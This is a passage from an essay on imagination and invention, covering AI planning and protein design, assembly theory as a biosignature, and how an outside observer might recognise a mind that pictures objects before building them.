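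These tests all bear on whether machines, like humans, can represent states that never existed, and researchers set the question in each one. The best checks on the answers came from running code, and the worst from asking one model to grade another. On this evidence, models can represent a changed world but easily lose track of it, particularly when it conflicts with something they have often read. Their failures are weak evidence that they lack the ability, as with the children who failed the story about the muddy floor but passed the test with the blocks. Most of the tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

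### Planning inside a learned model

Answering a question about an imaginary Paris does not change the real city. Hunter grants that a model cannot discover anything new about its surroundings if it cannot act on them, but points out that a program could learn to predict useful actions much as it learns to predict words. Some programs already choose actions by predicting their results.

Assran and colleagues at Meta (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe one that controls a robot arm. They first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, so that it learned to predict missing parts of a scene. They then added less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, from which it learned how an arm's movements change what a camera sees. To move an object, it repeats three steps:

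1. It looks at the scene through a camera, makes up many short sequences of movements, and predicts how the scene would look after each of them.
2. It scores each predicted scene by how closely it matches a photograph of the goal. It then makes variations on the best sequences and scores those as well.
3. It carries out only the first movement of the best sequence, looks again and starts over.

The last step stops errors from building up. Suppose the gripper is 10 centimetres from a cup and should move 4 centimetres closer, but slips and moves only 2. The next round of predictions starts from its actual position, 8 centimetres away. The program turns each scene into a long list of numbers and compares the lists instead of measuring these distances.

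In two laboratories new to the program, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in about 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in about 65%. For this task the researchers supplied photographs of the intermediate stages, so the program did not have to work out the order of events.

The robot scores possible futures in the way that active inference describes, because its programmers wrote the scoring into it, whereas a real hen may not. Each scene the robot predicts represents an arrangement of objects, correctly or not, and guides the arm before that arrangement exists. A programmer could also change one prediction and nothing else, then see whether the arm moved differently, which nobody could do with Goddard's thoughts about Mars. The robot is therefore unusually clear evidence that a nonliving system can represent a possible future and thereby help bring it about.

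A robot arm's attempt to match a photograph of a goal is no evidence that it can go beyond experience. Somebody had to put the cup in the right place to take the photograph, so the state the robot was trying to reach had already existed. The researchers chose that goal and could see whether the arm had reached it.

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Dreamer that plans further ahead. Dreamer alternates between acting in its environment and practising inside its own predictions, and it learned to collect diamonds in the computer game Minecraft without watching anyone play. A player first has to make several tools, ending with an iron pickaxe. Each tool is a means to the next, much as the masons' wooden frame was a means to the arch. However, the researchers rewarded Dreamer for each of twelve milestones on the way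 to the diamond, so every stage was worth reaching for its own sake, as in evolution but not in building an arch. The game's designers had also fixed which materials make which tools, so Dreamer could discover their recipes but could not have invented a tool they had not thought of.

### New proteins and new proofs

Only results that nobody had before can show that a machine can go beyond what it has encountered. In *De novo designed proteins neutralize lethal snake venom toxins*, Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025) used software to design proteins that block toxins from cobras and related snakes by binding to them.

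The main program, RFdiffusion, learned from the structures of known proteins. Its makers added random noise to these structures, and the program practised removing it. To design a protein, it starts with a random cloud of points beside the toxin and removes "noise" a little at a time, until the cloud becomes a chain folded to fit the toxin's surface. A second program proposes amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a third predicts whether they would. The researchers discarded designs that looked unpromising and made some of the others in the laboratory.

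Many of those failed too. The best ones bound their toxins tightly, and X-ray measurements showed that they had almost exactly the shapes the software had predicted. When the researchers gave mice both a lethal dose of a toxin and one of the proteins, 80% to 100% of the mice survived, depending on the toxin, the protein and the dose.

No known organism makes these proteins, and there are far too many possible chains for anybody to have found one by random trial. How the software reached them also resembles Marletto's account of thought. The random cloud and the half-formed shapes that follow it would be useless as proteins, but no animal has to survive with them, so the program can pass through them on its way to one that works.

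This is a serious problem for the argument that AI only looks back. RFdiffusion learned entirely from existing proteins, most of which evolution had produced, yet it designed new ones. Felin and Holweg would probably reply that human scientists supplied the aim, as they say of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The team did decide which toxins to block and which part of each toxin the protein should cover, but it did not picture the proteins themselves. Nobody would have made those particular proteins without the program's designs, and this is the kind of dependence that Walker's claim about rockets requires.

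Mathematicians have also left goals for anyone to pursue. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems that are still open. Epoch AI, which measures progress in AI, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open problems in a fixed-budget run.

That is a success rate of about 3%, but mathematicians had not solved the other 66 either. Felin and Holweg concede that a language model might produce new knowledge by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a correct proof, because a single wrong step would invalidate it. People are more likely to mistake an old result for a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that the model had only found solutions already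 in print.

Proofs and proteins support different parts of the claim. With a new proof, a system goes beyond what anyone had worked out, and mathematicians can check the proof without trusting its author. But a theorem is not a state of the world that someone brings about, so the protein is a closer parallel to a rocket. It was a new physical object that a program represented before it existed, and the mice's survival did not depend on anyone believing in the design.

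### Where the line would run

People set the goal in all these cases. Felin and Holweg think that finding the right problem takes a higher form of intelligence than solving it, and that AI has shown no sign of this ability. But human engineers also work towards other people's goals. The German army decided what it wanted the V-2 for, and von Braun's team still had to imagine a rocket that did not exist. So a machine that is given its goal could still imagine the means.

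Somebody nevertheless had to be the first to want a space rocket, and none of these tests gave a machine the chance to do anything similar. To test this, researchers could give a machine tools and materials but no task, and see whether it thought of a new kind of object and built it. Most people would fail this test in any reasonable time, so researchers would have to compare many machines with many people.

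Another objection is that machines get their abilities from people. Language models learn from human writing, and RFdiffusion learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. On this view, a machine that invents something is an extension of human intelligence, like a telescope, rather than a separate system. But people learn from others too, and someone who grew up without meeting another person would be very unlikely to invent a rocket. Whether two systems differ in kind depends on what each can do, not on where the capacity came from. The source does matter as evidence about evolution, because a program that learned from people cannot show that this sort of imagination evolved twice, as a crow that invented a machine would.

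If a machine does pass, chimpanzees and crows will be no closer to building a rocket, so the break between humans and other animals would remain. Machines would join humans on one side of it, as Walker expected. Closing the break would take intermediate cases, and machines may supply some, because researchers can train a series of models in the same way and change only their size. Hunter notes that small models write ungrammatical babble, while larger ones follow rules of grammar that nobody programmed into them, and he expects logic to emerge in the same way. If invention also appeared as models grew, that would show that a threshold effect is possible in principle. It would not show that human brains crossed a threshold too, since brains and language models learn very differently.

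Walker's distinction and Felin and Holweg's may both be real, because they depend on different capacities. Walker asks whether a system can represent things outside its own past, which the protein software can do and bacteria can't. Felin and Holweg stress acting without being prompted, which fruit flies do but a program that waits for instructions doesn't. Goddard had both capacities, since he wanted to reach Mars before anyone asked him to and could work out on paper what sort of rocket might do it. The protein software has only the first and relies on its users for the second.

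## Whether such a mind could be recognised from outside

Goddard kept a diary, and programmers can watch a protein-design program run. Somebody who found a strange metal probe drifting between the stars would have to infer from the probe alone that its makers had imagined it before it existed. Chemists have attempted an easier version of this task, trying to tell from molecules whether anything living helped make them.

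### Counting steps in whisky and granite

In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021), Marshall, Mathis, Walker, Cronin and colleagues wanted a test for life that would work even if alien chemistry were nothing like Earth's. They reasoned that each extra joining step needed to build a molecule gives random chemistry more ways to go wrong, so a molecule with a high assembly index, which requires many such steps, should hardly ever form by chance.

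The chances fall quickly with each added step. In a simplified version of their calculation, the first step can produce one thing, the second four, the third nine, and so on, all equally likely. The chance of following one particular route for 15 steps is then 1 in (15!)², or about 1 in 1.7 × 10²⁴. A mole, the chemist's standard amount of a substance, contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so random joining would probably not produce even one copy in a mole. In the researchers' own model, where some joins were up to 10,000 times as likely as others, molecules became about this rare at an index of between 15 and 20.

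The number of copies also matters, because a single complicated object could be a fluke. Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, combine complexity and copy number in one formula. For each type of object in a sample of N objects, they add eᵃ × (n − 1)/N, where a is its assembly index and n is the number of copies. In a sample of 1,000 objects, a single object with an index of 15 adds nothing, while two copies add about 3,270. A hundred copies of an object with an index of 5 add only about 15. An intricate snow crystal with no duplicate therefore adds nothing, which is the right result if no stored pattern produced it.

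The researchers measured the index with a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart and weighs the pieces. A molecule with a varied structure usually breaks into more kinds of piece than a simple or symmetrical one. In tests on more than 100 molecules whose index they had already calculated, the number of kinds of piece correlated with the index at 0.89. They could then estimate the index of an unknown molecule by counting the kinds of piece, without working out its structure.

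Marshall and colleagues tried this on bacteria, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky, and on granite, limestone and the products of experiments that imitate the chemistry of the early Earth. They also tested coal, burnt yeast and several samples whose origin they did not yet know, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite. Only material from living things gave estimates above about 15. Some of that material, including bay sediment and some of the whisky, gave lower estimates, because living things also make simple molecules. We can therefore conclude little from a low reading, but Marshall and colleagues took a high one as a clear sign of life or technology.

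Cronin's group has since adapted the method for the simpler instruments that missions to Titan and Europa may carry. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning program to estimate the index from a single round of breaking the molecule apart. The program did much better than simple formulas, though its accuracy depended on keeping the instrument's settings the same.

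### Minerals above the line

The threshold of 15 is based on a modest number of non-living samples, and other non-living chemistry might exceed it. In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) looked at clusters of metal, oxygen and other atoms that become part of certain mineral crystals. Clusters from four minerals scored above 15 by the counting method used for the original threshold. Two of them still scored 18 each by a stricter method, which looks for the true minimum number of joins.

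Of these two minerals, ewingite forms where there is plenty of oxygen, which on Earth comes from living things, but ilmajokite forms without any help from life. Hazen and colleagues concluded that an index of 15 or more is not an unambiguous sign of life.

Walker and colleagues replied that the threshold applies only to organic molecules with covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, and only to measured indices. They argued that the mineral clusters keep pairing with other charged particles in solution, so nobody could count identical copies. They expect minerals to have a threshold too, but not necessarily the same one.

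The critics (Hazen, Burns and colleagues, 2024) answered in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’* that the bonds in these clusters are also largely covalent, and that crystals up to a millimetre across imply at least a billion copies. They added, in the theory's favour, that the non-living clusters all seem to have an assembly index below about 25, which some biological molecules greatly exceed.

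Walker and colleagues' reply preserves the threshold but makes it less useful to an outside observer. *Measuring Molecular Complexity* recommends the index because it doesn't assume that alien chemistry resembles Earth's. But if each class of material needs its own threshold, someone has to find it by testing living and non-living examples of that class, and the finder of an unfamiliar probe might have no other examples to test.

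### What a ZIP file can do

Another criticism is that the assembly index is an old idea under a new name. A program that makes ZIP files shortens a document by storing each repeated stretch of text only once. It would handle ABRACADABRA much as the index does, by writing ABRA the first time and pointing back to it the second.

In *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (2024), Uthamacumaran, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues applied several such methods to the data from the 2021 study. Across 99 molecules, scores from LZW, a common compression method, had a correlation of 0.87 with the assembly index. Across 18 of the samples, scores from a method that only shortens runs of the same symbol had a correlation of 0.9. The group concluded that ordinary measures separate living from non-living material at least as well as the index does.

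*Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the assembly index is equivalent to compression methods from the 1970s. Defenders could point out that computing the exact index takes far longer than making a ZIP file, so the two cannot be the same procedure. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) treats this slowness as a fault.

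Walker and colleagues consider standard information theory subjective because an observer has to decide what counts as a symbol, whereas anybody can measure how a molecule breaks. Rutter and colleagues similarly prefer the index to two established scores of molecular complexity, because a chemist must work out the molecule's structure before calculating those scores. But this reasoning does not rebut Uthamacumaran and colleagues, who also ran their compression methods directly on the records of how the samples broke.

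The minerals are a bigger problem than compression programs for someone who only wants to find life. If a compression program can also sort the samples, it is another test that works. Its success would do more damage to the idea that the assembly index captures how selection brings things into existence, since a program can compress a file without any account of where the file came from.

### The same molecule from a tree and a flask

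Neither measure can show that anyone imagined a molecule. Yew trees make Taxol, and chemists first built it from simpler substances in 1994. Natural and synthetic Taxol have the same structure, and therefore the same assembly index. Marshall and colleagues accordingly attribute high assembly indices to living "or technological" processes.

*Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* describes many complex drugs as technosignatures, or signs of technology, because nobody could have made them without it. Chemists can reasonably say this because they know which drugs came from laboratories, but a visitor who found a pill on an empty planet could not tell from the drug's assembly index that technology had produced it. She would have the same difficulty with the new proteins that block snake venom, because software designed them but they consist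 of the same amino acids as any other protein.

An object's surroundings can help show how it originated. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* argues that a molecule's complexity alone can't establish its origin, and that its meaning depends on whether the local geology could have produced, concentrated and preserved it. Archaeologists do much the same when they judge a chipped stone by the stones around it. Someone trying to tell design from natural selection would likewise have to look for traces of how the object came about.

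### Signs that somebody imagined it first

A plan or a scale model would be the most direct evidence of such a mind, since it represents an object without doing the object's job. In the 1840s the engineer William Fairbairn tested a one-sixth-scale model of an iron tube before workers built the Britannia Bridge in Wales, where trains ran through such tubes. But a model can also copy something that already exists, as a souvenir Eiffel Tower does, so whoever found one would need to show that it was older than the first full-sized example.

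An outside observer would also have to distinguish plans from genomes, which guide the growth of bodies that do not exist yet. A genome comes only from ancestors that lived and bred, so a drawing of something nobody had built would be better evidence of imagination than a plan of something common.

Abandoned prototypes are weaker evidence. Evolution has left many extinct forms, but each worked well enough to survive for a time. An inventor's rejects may never have worked, like the whirling weight that Goddard hoped would lift him to Mars. A heap of such failures would suggest that somebody kept pursuing a goal, but it would not show that they pictured the solution, since a person trying parts at random would also leave a heap.

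The finder could also ask whether every route to the object passes through a useless stage, as seems true of the masons' arch, but it is easy to overlook a route. In the deserts of Utah, water, ice and gravity made natural arches by removing rock from solid walls, which held each arch up until it could stand by itself. An arch of separately cut blocks is harder to explain this way.

Here is how four objects would fare:

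| Object | Plan or scale model | Prototypes that never worked | Useless stage on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termite mound | None known | None known | None known |
| Beaver dam | None known | None known | None known |
| Stone arch bridge | Sometimes | Sometimes | Half-built arch |
| Single unfamiliar probe | Only if it carries one | None nearby | Hard to tell |

Some termite mounds are several metres high and contain shafts that help air to circulate. Termites could build them without a plan, although the mounds look planned. Each stage is useful because the colony lives in the mound while it grows, and a worker can contribute without any idea of the whole, for example by adding soil where others have recently added some.

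A low beaver dam already holds back some water, and each added branch raises the pond a little. Beavers often abandon a dam after eating the nearby trees, so an observer who counted every abandoned structure as a prototype would wrongly conclude that beavers test designs. Beavers may picture a finished dam, but their dams are no evidence that they do.

The bridge gives the best evidence. On the Pont du Gard, a Roman aqueduct in southern France, some stones still stick out where the builders rested their wooden supports. The supports are gone, but the stones show that the bridge went through a stage when it could not yet carry water. This is evidence that the builders planned ahead, but not that they invented the arch, which was already old. To find out whether anyone had imagined a new kind of object, the finder would need the earliest arches, which are the least likely to survive.

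The probe is harder to judge than the bridge. It might carry instruments suited to a planet it had not reached, either because its maker planned for that planet or, if the probe could copy itself, because earlier probes with similar instruments had survived and made copies. A coconut's husk has the second kind of history. It keeps the coconut afloat on the way to a new beach, and it exists because earlier coconuts drifted ashore and grew. A picture on board the probe would help, such as the one on the plaques that NASA fixed to Pioneer 10 and 11, which shows the spacecraft's outline behind two human figures. Under Walker and colleagues' formula, a single probe would score nothing as a whole, although thousands of identical parts inside it might count.

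### Storms and pulsars

Stephen Wolfram would think this finder had started with the wrong question. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he describes a spacecraft that reaches a planet with complicated swirling patterns. It sends down a probe, the swirls change slightly, and the spacecraft responds with another probe. Most people would call this physics, not conversation. The spacecraft then approaches Earth, picks up radio signals and sends a signal back, and a mobile-phone mast replies. Wolfram points out that this exchange is also a physical process and asks what makes it different.

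His answer depends on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. He thinks of every physical process as a computation, and the principle holds that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of any other, including a human brain. He bases this on studies of very simple programs, many of which behave in ways as complicated as much longer ones do. If he is right, the swirls and the weather carry out computations as sophisticated as a person's.

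People, then, call something intelligent if they can relate it to their own purposes. Wolfram similarly describes technology as taking what already exists and applying it to human purposes. A storm on the distant planet becomes technology if somebody finds a way to charge a battery with it. On this view, the finder of the probe is detecting something close enough to human activity for her to recognise a use for it, rather than intelligence in general.

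The history of radio astronomy supports part of this. In 1899 the inventor Nikola Tesla picked up repeated signals in Colorado that seemed to follow the pattern one, two, three, and he came to believe they were a greeting from another planet. Nobody knows for certain what he heard. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a student at Cambridge, noticed radio pulses about 1.34 seconds apart. She and her colleagues half-jokingly called the source LGM-1, for "little green men".

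Antony Hewish, who led the project, looked for the small changes in the pulses' timing that would occur if they came from a planet orbiting a star. He found only the changes due to the Earth's own motion. Bell Burnell then found a similar source in another part of the sky, and two civilisations were unlikely to have chosen the same odd way of signalling at the same time. The sources turned out to be pulsars, collapsed stars that sweep a beam of radio waves past the Earth as they spin.

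Regular signals had suggested a mind because people use them. Looking for regularity can also miss a mind. A thoroughly compressed message has no repeats left to remove, so a listener who doesn't know how to unpack it could mistake it for noise.

Wolfram's principle is still a conjecture, and it addresses a different question from Walker's claim. Two processes can be equally sophisticated as computations even if only one of them represents anything. A computer's forecast of tomorrow's storm can be wrong, but the storm is not wrong about anything. No part of the storm represents a pattern that has not formed yet and steers the storm towards it. The principle may show that complexity is common, in which case complexity would be a poor test for imagination.

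### In the eye of the beholder

Intelligence may not be a property that anyone could detect. Aeon's *why intelligence exists only in the eye of the beholder* calls it a "hominin-shaped heuristic", a shortcut people use to notice qualities they value in one another. This would explain why some scholars think planning or abstraction matters most, while others choose an animal's ability to recognise itself in a mirror. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes a related habit in discussions of AI, where people rank all minds on a single scale with humans as the benchmark.

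Both observations are good reasons to distrust a general score for intelligence, but weaker reasons to distrust a judgement about a specific capacity. Whether a mushroom tastes good depends on who is eating it, but it contains a particular poison or doesn't regardless of the eater. Likewise, a representation of an unbuilt object can have helped to bring that object about even if nobody admires the result. Human taste may still explain why people chose to ask about building things rather than navigating an ocean or keeping a forest alive.

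### Changing one thing inside

Woodward's account of causes suggests a way to look for the capacity to imagine states of the world that never existed, even in a system very unlike us. An investigator could change one of the system's internal states, keep everything else the same as far as possible, and see whether the system then made something different. This test doesn't require the system to look or behave like a person, or the investigator to understand what its parts are for.

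Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach to language models in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They suggest that a model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They separate finding a state that encodes such a distinction from interpreting it, because researchers could locate the state, alter it and record how the model's behaviour changed without being able to say what the state was about. This is a proposed research programme, so whether models contain many such states is still an open question.

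However, the test is too broad on its own. The geneticist Edward Lewis bred fruit flies with four wings instead of two by combining mutations. The change in the genome came before the extra wings and determined whether they grew, but nobody would say the egg had imagined them. Levin's two-headed worms would pass the test in the same way.

The test would be stricter if the finder also looked for options the system had considered and rejected. Meta's robot arm would pass, because its programmers can see the movements it scored and rejected. A fly's egg does not compare a two-winged body with a four-winged one before growing one of them, so it would fail. If an alien machine compared several devices before building any, and altering the comparison changed which one it built, that would be good evidence of imagination in the sense that matters for Walker's claim.

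The finder would still need some idea of what the internal states stood for to tell a comparison of possible devices from a routine adjustment that happened to affect the product. She might learn this by watching which states came before which devices, much as Lai and colleagues first recorded which brain activity went with which places and then made that activity produce a new effect. But she would need access to the maker while it was working. If the makers of a probe had died a million years ago, she would have only the plans, prototypes and useless stages to study.

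### Walker's perceptual filter

Walker's deeper worry is that complex forms of life may lose the ability to notice one another. Many people explain the apparent absence of aliens by a "great filter", a stage at which civilisations usually fail or destroy themselves. In the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Fridman and Walker discussed a "great perceptual filter", under which aliens might exist but be impossible to perceive.

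The idea comes from Walker's view that living things are extended in time. She thinks of a person as the present end of a history about four billion years long, and of technology as a continuation of that history. As a planet's life develops, it packs more of this history into the same small volume. For example, people now build virtual worlds that seem large from inside but take up hardly any space. Walker wonders whether a sufficiently developed civilisation might turn inward in this way until nothing outside could detect it. When Fridman summed up the idea as complexity making other complex creatures harder to perceive, she said she hoped not but worried about it. She also said she was not sure she agreed with her own argument.

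Her example is microbes. People descended from them and lived among them, but for most of history did not know they were there. This gives some support to her worry, since being close relatives did not help people notice them. But microbes escaped notice because they were small, not because they had grown too complex. The growing complexity of human technology also ended the problem by producing the microscope, whereas a better instrument would not remove the blind spots that Wolpert has in mind.

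Life could also be hard to recognise even in plain view. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *The Origin of Life on Earth and Alien Worlds*, Walker mentioned the idea of a "shadow biosphere", a form of life on Earth so alien that nobody has identified it. In 2024 she recalled Carl Sagan's suggestion that visitors to Earth might take cars for the dominant form of life because there are so many of them. The visitors would see the same activity that people see but attribute it to the wrong things.

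A sender who wants to be noticed can make recognition easier. One of Walker's students is modelling aliens that signal like fireflies. Firefly species may have evolved different rhythms so that they can tell one another apart, and the modelled aliens must flash in a way that stands out from background pulsars. Both sides must be able to see the same pulsars, but they do not need a shared language or body plan. This method would not help anyone recognise a civilisation that is not trying to communicate. Nobody has evidence that any civilisation has disappeared from view in the way Walker fears.

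### Missed minds and false alarms

Treating inventions as the sign of imagination would miss any mind that imagines but does not build. Dolphins have no hands, and if they told each other stories, the stories would leave no lasting trace. A visitor who looked for machines on Earth before anyone carved the Lion Man would have found stone tools and perhaps concluded that their makers could not imagine much.

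The opposite mistake is to credit a process with imagination when it makes elaborate things without it, as a termite colony or natural selection does. This mistake would be common if imagined objects were rare. Suppose ten out of a million strange objects had imaginative makers. A test that found all ten but was wrong about one in a thousand of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the objects it picked out would have imaginative makers.

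A stricter test would reduce the false alarms but miss more minds. Raising the assembly index threshold from 15 to 25 would exclude the mineral clusters, but also every living sample with a reading in between. Requiring a dated plan would exclude the termite mound, along with any bridge whose builders kept the plan in their heads.
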